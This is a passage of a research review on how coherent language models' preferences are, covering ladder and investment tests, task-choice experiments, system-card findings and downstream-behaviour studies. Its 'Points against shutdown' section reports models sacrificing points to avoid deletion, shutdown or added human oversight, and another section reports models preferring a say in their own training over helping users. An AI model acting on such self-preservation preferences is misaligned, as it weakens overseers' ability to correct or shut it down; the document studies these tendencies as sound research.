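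In the last column, by contrast, accuracy in direct comparisons rises with size in both modes. With reasoning off, Nano ordered 24 of the 100 ladders without a mistake, Mini 56 and the standard model 70. Llama 3.1 8B ordered 34 and Ministral 3B 12. This trend agrees with the original study. However, GPT-5.5 approved the set of ladders and comes from the same developer as GPT-5.4, so the ladders may suit the GPT-5.4 models.

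The ladder results therefore don't contradict the original finding about a fixed list, but they count against the broader claim that larger models' values extend more consistently to new options. The smallest model in the ladder test had 3 billion parameters, whereas Mazeika and colleagues' smallest had 0.5 billion, so the test can't rule out an improvement between those sizes.

### Reasoning and post-training

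Turning reasoning on raised the pass rate of GPT-5.4 Nano by 33 percentage points, Mini by 20 and the standard model by 17. Nano with reasoning did better than the standard model without it.

Flatter curves could account for part of this gain, since the share with an upward trend fell at all three sizes, but they can't account for all of it for Nano. With reasoning on, at least 35 percent of Nano's curves both passed and had an upward trend, because the two shares, 58.2 and 76.8 percent, add up to 135 percent. With reasoning off, at most 25.3 percent did both, since only that share passed. The same calculation is inconclusive for the other two sizes.

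The effect was much weaker in other model families. Reasoning raised the pass rate from 76.0 to 80.1 percent for Opus 4.6 and from 71.9 to 74.0 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, but lowered it from 79.5 to 70.7 percent for GLM-4.5. The GPT-5.4 runs were also limited to 150 or 200 tokens (the small pieces of text that models produce), compared with 3,000 for the other reasoning models. If hidden reasoning counted towards the limit, GPT-5.4 may have run out of tokens on harder questions, and the researchers excluded answers they couldn't interpret.

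Reasoning has a similarly modest effect on moral judgements. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares instant answers with reasoned ones in five leading models. Agreement between the models hardly changed, from 0.78 to 0.79, where 1 is complete agreement. Inconsistency in judgements about people from different demographic groups fell in three models and rose in none. Reasoning may therefore make a model more consistent with itself without increasing agreement between models. The amount of reasoning also varied widely, from an average of 33 tokens per question for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

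The ladder test's evidence on post-training comes from comparing two versions of GLM-4.5. The base model, which had only been pretrained, passed on 10.1 percent of curves, while the chat version with reasoning off passed on 79.5 percent. Ajayi and colleagues take this as strong support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many possible characters and that post-training selects from among them.

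But the researchers scored the base model by the probabilities of the answer letters and the chat version by counting its answers. Probabilities rarely tie exactly, so a tiny dip can make a curve fail. Counted answers at temperature 0 often give neighbouring steps the same win rate, which counts as a pass. This difference in scoring could explain some of the gap.

The paper also contradicts itself about whether the base model prefers better or worse outcomes. An appendix describes a strong trend towards the worse versions, but the results table reports a significant upward trend in 87.4 percent of curves. If the appendix is right, the low pass rate reflects a consistent preference for worse outcomes, or a scoring error, rather than inconsistency. The 69-point gap is therefore weak evidence about how much post-training improves consistency.

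### The axioms of choice in an investment task

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested 12 models with reasoning off on a much narrower set of choices. Each option was an investment portfolio with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. One might offer 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10, and another 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20. Buchanan and Foster then checked whether the models' choices met standard axioms, the conditions economists expect rational choices to meet.

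When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. The models did nearly as well on transitivity, measured as how often a model's third choice followed from its first two. The table shows scores for transitivity and for independence, an axiom explained below, in the four families with a smaller and a larger model of similar age. A score of 1 is perfect on both measures.

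| Model | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.503 |

Random answers would score about 0.5 for transitivity, but models with 8 billion parameters are already close to the maximum. Size may still help a little. With two other wordings of the question, the lowest scores of three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters fell to about 0.9, while the open-weight models with at least 14 billion parameters stayed above 0.96. However, Llama 3.1 8B still scored well with these wordings.

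This is compatible with the trend Mazeika and colleagues found, because the task is far easier than theirs. A model can rank portfolios consistently by subtracting a penalty for risk from the return, but it has no such formula for comparing a kayak with a fall in global poverty. Other simple tasks also produce near-perfect scores in weak models. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues, who asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods. Its average consistency score was above 0.997, where 1 means no contradictions, and was higher than the average for people in similar experiments.

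Independence of irrelevant alternatives was much harder for the models to satisfy. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, which shouldn't change the odds of choosing A over B. They scored any change as follows:

D = ln(odds of A over B with two options) − ln(odds of A over B with three)

score = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

If the third option raises the odds of choosing A over B from 3:1 to 6:1, the score is 0.67, and A's share of the choices between the two rises from 75 to 86 percent. A change from 1,000:1 to 2,000:1 also scores 0.67, although the model chooses A over B almost every time both before and after the change. A model with strong preferences can therefore score badly without changing what it picks.

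Larger models score lower on independence than the smaller ones in three of the four families, and about the same in the fourth. This suggests that consistency does not grow with scale, although preference strength could explain part of the difference. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk at different strengths. Their independence scores were 0.948 at the lowest strength, 0.857 at twice that strength and 0.496 at four times. In the Llama and Qwen pairs, the larger model also responded more strongly to return and risk. GPT-4o responded more strongly than GPT-4o mini to risk but less strongly to return, so it is unclear whether strength explains its lower independence score.

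They conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not, and that this unstable intensity affects choices only when two options are close in value. Mazeika and colleagues' measures of fit and cycles mostly concern order, so a model can do well on them and still change how strongly it prefers one option over another when an irrelevant option appears.

The training runs also provide clearer evidence than GLM-4.5 that training can change a model's consistency without changing its size. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B only to match the target choices, its independence score for one attitude to risk was 0.355. The score rose to 0.948 after they added training data and penalised the model for reacting to an option's position or to an irrelevant third option.

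Written reasoning did not help in this task. When the researchers told four small models to explain themselves before choosing, position bias grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first was worth about as much as 4.5 extra percentage points of expected return without an explanation, and about 14 with one. In Qwen3 8B, the bias also switched from the first option to the second. These results show that reasoning before answering doesn't always make choices more consistent. They don't contradict the gains in GPT-5.4, because asking a small model to explain its answer is different from using a model trained to reason.

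### Stated prices and offers

A model's ranking of options can be consistent even if the amounts it assigns to them are not. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested the amounts by asking six models about flights, apartments and hotels in two ways. One question asked for the most a described user would pay for an item. The other gave two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them.

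The answers should be consistent with each other. Suppose a model says that the user would pay at most $400 for flight X and $450 for flight Y. If X costs $300 and Y costs $380, X is worth $100 more than its price and Y $70 more. The user should therefore prefer X, and Y's price would have to fall by $30 to make them indifferent. If the model instead answers that Y's price would have to rise by $20, its answers disagree about which flight the user prefers, as well as by how much.

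The researchers put each question to each model 15 times and compared the averages. The table shows how often the two methods gave significantly different answers, and how often they clearly favoured different offers. The last column gives the typical error left after fitting the best single set of utilities to the hotel answers, as a share of the average price.

| Model | Answers disagree | Preferred offer reverses | Remaining error, hotels |
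|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% | 44.9% |

No model's answers all fit a single set of utilities. Ford and colleagues also broke some changes into smaller ones, such as a slightly shorter flight at each step, and added up the answers. In all six models, the total was further from the direct answer with eight or 16 steps than with two.

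The counts of disagreements don't show that capable models are less consistent. Qwen 3.6 27B has the fewest disagreements, but also the largest remaining error for hotels. The most likely reason for its low count is that its answers vary more from one attempt to the next, which makes real disagreements harder to detect. For hotels, the error is smallest in the three closed models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For flights, GPT-OSS 120B has a smaller error than GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, so the ranking of models depends on the subject.

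The audit also asked the model to estimate someone else's preferences rather than state its own. Each prompt described a user, for example one whose main priority was a low fare, and the model had to estimate what that person would pay. Inconsistent answers may show that the model is poor at pricing another person's wishes. The test is stricter than a test of transitivity, because the dollar amounts must agree as well as the order. People's stated prices also depend on how a question is framed, but Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so it is unknown whether the models are less consistent than the users they stood in for.

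## Whether preferences hold when the model must carry out its choice

The tests described so far used hypothetical outcomes and prices, so the models did not have to act on their answers. A study that Wang and colleagues released in August 2026 required each model to start the work it picked. The study tested 20 models from ten providers, with scores on the Artificial Analysis index ranging from 12 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 57 (GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

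### Three kinds of work

In the first experiment, each model made 900 choices between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as putting 20 or 40 words in alphabetical order. Three task types were tedious (sorting words, converting temperatures and writing numbers as Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). The longer version always had twice as many items, up to 160.

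In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers took 180 questions from Quora in nine categories, such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgements, and added 20 in a tenth category they call leisure. To create the leisure questions, they let models write essays on anything they liked, then had a model invent questions that would call for similar essays. One of these questions is about what makes fungi so special.

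The third experiment used 180 professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy, which came from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark.

Models compared questions only within sets of ten, each with one question from every category. The 20 sets gave 900 pairs and 2,400 triples that could form a cycle. The occupational tasks gave 720 pairs and 1,680 triples.

### Cycles, strength and position bias

On the questions, the share of triples that formed a cycle fell as index scores rose (r = −0.67, where r is the correlation). Average preference strength rose with index scores on both the questions (r = 0.51) and the occupational tasks (r = 0.55). Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with six other measures in place of the index, and the trends kept the same direction on all of them. One of these measures was the model's release date, which predicted the cycle rate on questions about as well as the index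 did (r = −0.69). The trend may therefore reflect newer training methods as much as greater ability.

Fewer cycles and stronger preferences may also be a single finding, since stronger preferences alone would produce fewer cycles by chance. This matters most if each model compared each pair only once, as the design suggests, because the noise could not then be averaged out over repeated answers.

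Position bias also complicates the cycle counts, which use the raw answers, because a model that often chooses by position tends to produce more cycles. The researchers therefore recalculated the trend without models whose position bias exceeded 200 Elo points. A bias of that size makes a model pick its favoured position about 76 percent of the time when it values both options equally.

On the questions, this left 14 models, and the cycle trend weakened to r = −0.60. That was still statistically significant, but the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, was −0.43 and not significant. On the occupational tasks, 13 models remained and the correlation was −0.25, also not significant. With so few models, that result is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.7 to 0.35, so it neither confirms nor rules out a trend.

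Wang and colleagues still regard the unfiltered figures as more representative, arguing that cyclical choices are incoherent whether they come from position bias or inconsistent utilities. Their argument is reasonable for someone who deploys a model and cares only about what it picks. It is less convincing as evidence that more capable models have better-ordered preferences, because a model that picks the first option regardless of its content is not expressing a preference between the two options.

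A drawback of the filter is that it changes the mix of models as well as the amount of position bias. All six models it removed from the question experiment ran without reasoning, as did six of the seven it removed from the occupational one, and the remaining models are mostly reasoning models. The results for preference strength are firmer evidence than either set of cycle figures because they exclude position bias without dropping any models.

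### Avoidance of tedious work

The clearest preference that grows with capability is for shorter tedious tasks. To measure it, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's choices on each type of task:

P(chooses the shorter version) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b · log₂ T)))

T is the average length, in tokens, of the model's output for the shorter version, and a and b are fitted numbers. To calculate a model's gap, the researchers averaged each curve over the model's usual range of lengths, then subtracted the average for creative tasks from the average for tedious ones. This removes any general preference for short answers. If a model chose the shorter version of tedious tasks 70 percent of the time and of creative tasks 45 percent of the time, its gap would be 25 percentage points.

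The gap rose steeply with capability among the nine models that always reason (r = 0.83). The trend was weaker and not statistically significant among the nine that ran without reasoning (r = 0.58). In the models without reasoning, the gap grew mainly because more capable models chose shorter tedious tasks more often. More capable reasoning models did this too, but they also chose longer creative tasks more often.

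Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but a concern for accuracy could produce the same choices. Because the prompt rules out showing any working, a model that converts 160 temperatures may well get some wrong, whereas a metaphor can't be wrong in the same sense. More capable models might choose the shorter list because they are more likely to complete it correctly. Repeating the test with tedious tasks that models almost never get wrong would help separate the two explanations.

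It is also unclear whether the growing gap is a new preference or a sharper form of an existing one. A model that chose at random, or purely by position, would have no gap. If a weak model already leaned slightly towards shorter tedious tasks, making it more decisive would widen the gap without adding a preference. The move towards longer creative tasks is harder to explain this way if the less capable reasoning models preferred the shorter versions, because sharpening a preference can't reverse it. The correlations alone don't show whether those models preferred the shorter versions.

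Many of the other preferences appeared at every level of capability. All 20 models disliked giving ethical judgements and recommending products, and nearly all ranked leisure questions first. All 20 also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. An unwelcome honest answer lowered a question's rating by an average of 310 Elo points, equivalent to odds of about six to one against it. A stronger model can hold these same preferences more firmly without ranking the questions differently.

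The occupational tasks showed some signs of new preferences. Strong models ranked the tasks more like other strong models than like weak ones, and more capable models tended to rank software development higher. Developers train recent models heavily on coding, which may explain the higher ranking.

The researchers also gave models free time with a computer and web access. More capable models used the tools more and covered more topics, while weaker ones often got confused and stopped early. Ability explains at least part of this difference, since a model that can't operate the tools has little chance to show what it would do with them.

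### Whether the work is a real stake

Economists often pay participants according to their choices, so that a careless answer costs them money. Wang and colleagues apply the same logic to models by making them do the work they choose. They contrast this with a 2025 experiment by Gu, Wang and Han, who told a model that it controlled a trolley and asked whether it would change the track. Gu and colleagues called the answer a revealed preference, although the trolley was hypothetical.

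The comparison with paid experiments is imperfect, because people value money for reasons unrelated to the experiment, whereas Wang and colleagues' experiment is partly meant to find out whether a model minds one task more than another. If a model is indifferent to the work, having to do it gives the model no reason to choose more carefully, and its answer is much like a stated preference, except that the model must then do the task.

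The occupational experiment also stopped the models after 300 tokens to save money. The researchers correctly point out that this could not have affected the models' decisions, because the models had no information about the limit when they chose. But this means the experiment depends on what a model expects to do, and a model may not represent that expected work as a drawback at all.

The design shows what a model will work on when someone gives it a choice. This matters in practice even if the model has no stake in the result, because a user who leaves the choice open will get different work depending on what the model picks. To find out whether having to carry out the choice changes what models choose, researchers could give the same models the same pairs of options with and without that requirement.

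One result suggests that a model's stated preferences can differ from its choices. Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies the welfare of AI systems, assessed two early versions of Claude Mythos Preview for its developer, Anthropic. The model's stated preferences between tasks were largely consistent, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted which ones it would choose. The form of the question may explain part of such a gap. *Mind the Gap* criticises earlier comparisons of stated and revealed preferences for relying heavily on forced choices between two options.

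### Task preferences across Claude models

The Eleos findings appear in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026. A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran on a new model. Anthropic's cards have included task preferences since Claude 4 in 2025. *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a forum post that repeats the Claude 4 test on other models, explains that Anthropic set the rating of an option to do nothing at zero. A negative rating therefore means that the model would rather do nothing than do the task.

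For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used 3,600 artificial tasks and compared the model's preference rankings with ratings of how difficult, helpful or harmful each task was. According to *Task Preferences*, an online digest of the card, difficulty predicted Mythos Preview's preferences better than it predicted those of any other model compared. Mythos Preview was also the first to show a statistically significant preference for tasks with more agency, meaning room to explore independently.

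A newly significant correlation could be counted as an additional preference, but significance depends on a cut-off. With 3,600 tasks, even a correlation of 0.04 would be significant at the usual 5 percent level. An earlier model might have had the same preference, with a correlation slightly below the cut-off.

The lists of favourite tasks show a clearer change. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured technical work such as debugging and proofs, while Mythos Preview favoured philosophical and imaginative projects. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were in between. Only Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview ranked designing new languages and worlds among their top tasks. The least preferred tasks hardly differed, as all four models put harassment, sabotage and other harmful requests at the bottom.

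Anthropic then varied the language-design task to find out what made it attractive. Mythos Preview's preference was just as strong for inventing systems of music, mathematics or ecology, but much weaker for writing only a vocabulary list. The apparent preference for invented languages was therefore a preference for complexity and novelty. This matches Wang and colleagues' finding that the more capable reasoning models chose shorter tedious tasks and longer creative ones. It also shows that counting preferences by topic can overstate their number, because one broad preference can look like several narrow ones.

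The wording of the question affected the results when it changed the standard for comparing tasks. Anthropic compared the rankings with the model's internal representations of emotion words. With the standard wording, highly ranked tasks tended to go with "awestruck" (correlation 0.50) and low-ranked ones with "indifferent" (−0.61). A casual wording, or asking which task the model would most enjoy, gave similar patterns. When Anthropic asked which task would be most helpful, the strongest positive correlation was with "desperate" (0.48), presumably because people in desperate situations need the most help.

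Wording affected the models' answers more when the questions were about the model's own treatment. Anthropic asked models to choose between helping a user in a small way, such as saving them a few hours, and making a change that Mythos Preview had suggested for its own welfare, such as having a say in its training. The table shows how often three models chose the welfare change under three versions of the question. In the second version, Anthropic told the models that its model welfare team was asking, and in the third it added a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare.

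| Model | Plain question | Welfare team | Note about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

(The card's text gives both 83 and 91 percent for Mythos Preview with the welfare team. The table follows the card's main result, which also fits the pattern in the other two models.)

The order of the models is the same in every column, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any single rate. For Opus 4.6, though, the option chosen more often depends on the wording. Mythos Preview also favored a small safety benefit over the welfare changes. When the alternative was to refuse a request for an insulting message, it chose the welfare change only 12 percent of the time, even with the welfare team in the prompt.

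Anthropic measured consistency by asking each question 30 times, varying the phrasing and order. Mythos Preview's answers differed from its own majority answer 8 percent of the time, and newer models were generally more consistent. So a model can answer paraphrases of a question consistently and still change its answer when the question includes a reason to answer differently.

### Advice, refusals and effort

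If a measured preference is a stable disposition, it might also show up where nobody asks the model to choose. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested this with five unnamed leading models and 72 entities a user might donate money to. They first ranked the entities by forced choice. When the models ordered 36 of them directly, the rankings were almost the same (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92).

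The models' advice on where to donate closely matched these rankings. When asked which of two entities a user should support, they produced rankings that correlated with their own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When they divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. However, giving this advice is similar to answering the original question. A model that says it prefers one charity to another will naturally recommend the one it prefers, and the prompt described the decision as subjective.

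Refusals are more informative, because the prompt did not ask the models to treat entities differently. Slama and colleagues counted the attempts needed to get a usable answer, and all five models refused more often when the question involved entities they ranked low. The reasons they gave also varied with the entity's rank. In three models, "this is a personal decision" accounted for 51 to 61 percent of refusals about the least preferred entities and 96 to 99 percent about the most preferred.

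The link was much weaker when the models had a task to do. The researchers gave them yes-or-no reading questions and told them correct answers would win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they ranked the entity highly, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern. In one of the first two, accuracy rose only from 88.9 percent for the least preferred entities to 89.5 percent for the most preferred. On longer tasks that required tools, no model's performance depended on the entity, although the test was too small to detect modest effects.

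Zhou and Ackerman looked for a larger effect on work that leaves more room for extra effort. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), seven models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. The researchers had first fitted a ranking to each model's choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4 percent of held-out choices, with all seven models between 93.4 and 95.6 percent. Qwen3.5 9B, the smallest of the models whose names give a size, scored 93.6 percent.

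Each model then did the same writing task under two prompts. Both described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two pieces without seeing the prompts. Leaving out ties, the work for the preferred outcome won about half of the 8,400 comparisons.

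The researchers ran three further contrasts to check that the judges could detect changes in effort. The table shows how often the first prompt in each row produced the better work.

| Prompts compared | First prompt wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
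| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models could therefore write better when asked to, and their work got worse when winning would support a harmful cause. Zhou and Ackerman also ruled out some simple explanations for why preferences had no effect. Larger differences in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality, and turning on reasoning made no difference on the essay task. The models weren't already doing their best either, since their work for preferred outcomes was no better than their work under the ordinary prompt, and the plea for effort easily beat that.

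They conclude that the rankings do not act as incentives. The evidence is good for writing quality, where the interval allows only a small effect. But a preference can matter without acting as an incentive. Someone may prefer one charity to another and still work equally carefully for both, particularly if their job requires it. Developers train assistants to help regardless of the cause, and a model can learn what the user wants from a plea for effort but not from the name of a funded project.

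The effect of harmful causes complicates this explanation, since it shows that a consequence mentioned in the prompt can move a model's effort away from its usual level. The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so preferences from deliberate safety training may influence behaviour more than those that appear only when someone asks a model to choose between countries or animals.

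Neither study shows a trend with capability. Slama and colleagues note that larger models' more coherent preferences might influence their actions more, or might still have little effect. Zhou and Ackerman's results across seven models lean towards the second possibility, but because of the cost, they did not test the most capable models available.

### Preferences inferred from decisions

Another approach is to infer preferences from the decisions themselves. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave models descriptions of patients and three options: diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate prompt, they asked for the probability p that the patient had the disease. They then looked for the costs of a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral that best explained the decisions:

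expected cost of diagnosing = (1 − p) · cost of a false alarm

expected cost of ruling out = p · cost of a missed disease

expected cost of deferring = cost of a deferral

Suppose the probability of disease, p, is 0.2, and the losses are 1 for a false diagnosis, 6 for a missed disease and 0.5 for deferring. The expected loss is then 0.8 for diagnosing the disease, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so a consistent model should defer. If the loss for deferring were 1 instead, the model should diagnose the disease. The researchers fitted the losses with a random utility model, in which the option with the lowest expected loss is the most likely choice but not a certain one.

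Yamin and colleagues also asked the models to state the relative costs they would use. The table shows how often each set of costs implied the decision the model made. For the last column, the researchers included the model's own estimate of p in the prompt and fitted the costs again. GPT-5 High and GPT-5 Minimal are the same model with more and less reasoning.

| Model | Stated costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, estimate in prompt |
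|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 High | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 Minimal | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The models described their own priorities poorly. They often said a missed disease was worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers derived those costs from the same decisions they used them to explain. Some models also deferred almost every time in some medical areas. A very low cost of deferral easily explains such decisions, so a high score there may simply reflect a habit of deferring.

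In the basic version, GPT-5 was less consistent at the High reasoning setting than at Minimal. With the estimate in the prompt, it was more consistent at High. This is likely because the model did not reliably make decisions using the same probability it gave when asked for one. Seeing the estimate also made models less inclined to defer, so the prompt seems to have changed their priorities as well as their information.

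The fitted costs had some predictive value beyond the decisions used to fit them. Yamin and colleagues told the models to use particular costs and predicted how much their decisions would improve, as measured by those costs. The predicted and actual improvements correlated at 0.56. Imperfect preferences can therefore still help predict behaviour, at least within one kind of decision.

Predicting choices in one setting from preferences measured in another seems harder. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to questions and used them to predict choices in games that involved money, a partner and the environment. It used only the final round of each game, so that planning ahead couldn't explain any mismatch. The predictions differed from the results most consistently for the model's own payoff. For the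 partner's payoff and the environment, the mismatch depended on the game and the model.

### Points against shutdown

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested whether models would give up points in a game to avoid a penalty. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and scores that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown or more human oversight, with a severity from 0 to 10. In a sixth, picking 2 earns free time. The researchers ran each version 50 times at every level for eight models. A model with a stable preference against a penalty should stop picking 3 once the penalty is severe enough.

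Of the 48 combinations of model and version, 23 showed a statistically significant response to severity. The researchers counted only five as showing coherent trade-offs, in which the model's choices changed smoothly or at a clear threshold. They found no trade-off in 26 combinations. They conclude that current models lack unified preferences.

That conclusion depends partly on strict definitions. How often GPT-4o picked 3 varied by 90 percentage points depending on how severely its capabilities would be restricted, but the researchers classed this as a weak trade-off because the change wasn't steady. As in the ladder test, a flat response can also be coherent, for example if a model's only preference is for points. The penalties were also imaginary, so this too tests stated preferences.

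Newer models did not always respond more than older ones in the same family. GPT-3.5 Turbo responded significantly in none of the six versions, GPT-4o in all six, and GPT-5 in four, though the effect in one of those four was very small. Gemini 1.5 Pro responded in none and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all six. Claude Opus 4.1 responded only to deletion, which it avoided at any severity above zero. The later Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all five penalties, but began to avoid deletion only around the middle of the severity scale.

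The prompt also told the models that their goal was to maximise their points. A model that follows instructions closely should pick 3 whatever the penalty, and more capable models usually follow instructions better. GPT-5's weaker response could therefore mean that it has weaker preferences about its own situation than GPT-4o, or that it obeys the instruction more strictly. Running the game without a stated goal would help distinguish these explanations.

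## How many separate rankings lie behind one model's choices

Most of the studies described so far fit a single ranking to each model and treat the choices that the ranking can't explain as noise. Chawla and colleagues tested whether that is justified. Seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, repeatedly had to choose between two items from the same list. There were four lists of 50 items each. Two lists called for judgement (which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice). The people in these dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about unavoidable crashes. The other two lists had right answers (which US city has more people, and which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life).

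Each model saw all 1,225 pairs on a list, under four versions of the instructions and in both orders, with random letters as labels.

### What a single ranking rules out

Suppose a model picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time. If one ranking lies behind these choices, C is further below A than it is below B, so the model should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. Statisticians call this condition strong stochastic transitivity:

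P(A beats C) ≥ the larger of P(A beats B) and P(B beats C)

The condition applies whenever both probabilities on the right are at least one half. It is stricter than a ban on cycles, because a model that picks A over C only 60 percent of the time has no cycle but still breaks the condition.

Chawla and colleagues tested it in four steps:

1. They worked out how often each item won on average against the other 49, and sorted the items by that figure.
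2. For every triple, they measured how far the top item's win rate over the bottom item fell short of the required level, and averaged the shortfalls.
3. They fitted a rising curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the gap between their average win rates. This curve represents a single ranking with noise.
4. They simulated choices from the curve 1,000 times and compared the simulated shortfalls with the real one.

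The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every combination of model and list. It was still larger when the researchers analyzed one version of the instructions and one presentation order at a time. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points (Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations) to 9.2 points (OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas).

The test counts against the Bradley–Terry model, but not necessarily against the Thurstone model in the original study. They therefore go too far in concluding that no single ranking, however noisy, can explain the choices. The condition holds only if the noise is equally large for every item, but Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome its own variance, so a ranking can break it. As in the ladder test, if A ranks just above B but has a much larger variance, A can beat C less often than B does.

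Unequal noise can't explain everything, though. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. With one ranking and independent noise, the item with the higher mean is preferred more than half the time whatever the variances, so a true cycle is impossible. But this is one triple out of 19,600, so it is only an illustration. Comparing the number of such cycles with the number the Thurstone model would produce by chance would be a better test of Mazeika and colleagues' approach.

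The curve in the third step is also an approximation. An item's average win rate depends on how many close rivals it has as well as on its own utility, so the same gap in win rates can reflect different gaps in utility in different parts of the list. Running the test on simulated choices from a single ranking would show how often it gives a false alarm.

### How consistent rankings combine into a cycle

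Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings and draws one of them each time it chooses. The idea comes from the study of voting, where people who each have consistent preferences can produce inconsistent majority preferences.

Suppose a model judges three jokes by wordplay, surprise or absurdity, each a third of the time.

| Standard | Funniest | Middle | Least funny |
|---|---|---|---|
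| Wordplay | Pun | One-liner | Story |
| Surprise | One-liner | Story | Pun |
| Absurdity | Story | Pun | One-liner |

The pun beats the one-liner on wordplay and absurdity, so it wins two-thirds of the time. The one-liner beats the story just as often, and the story beats the pun just as often. The pooled answers therefore form a cycle, even though each of the three rankings is consistent.

Two rankings are enough to break strong stochastic transitivity. If the model ranks jokes by wordplay 60 percent of the time and by absurdity the other 40 percent, the pun always beats the one-liner, and the one-liner beats the story 60 percent of the time. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the pun would then always beat the story, but it does so only 60 percent of the time.

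The researchers' mixture model turns this into a formula:

P(A beats B) = Σ πₖ · [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · Pₖ(A beats B) ]

The sum runs over the rankings. πₖ is how often the model uses ranking k, and Pₖ is the Bradley–Terry probability under that ranking. αₖ is the share of choices the model makes by coin flip, which the researchers included because models sometimes refuse to choose or say they are picking at random. They allowed up to five rankings and used a prior that favours putting most of the weight on a few.

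The effective number of rankings is then

exp( −Σ πₖ · ln πₖ )

The researchers fitted the same statistical model to human answers to the moral dilemmas and found three rankings, with weights of 59, 26 and 15 percent. The effective number of rankings is about 2.6 rather than three, because the smallest ranking counts for less than a full one.

### The counts for seven models

The table shows the effective number for each model, in order of size. An asterisk marks fits that did not meet the researchers' standard for numerical reliability.

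| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
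| Humans | 2.57 | – | – | – |

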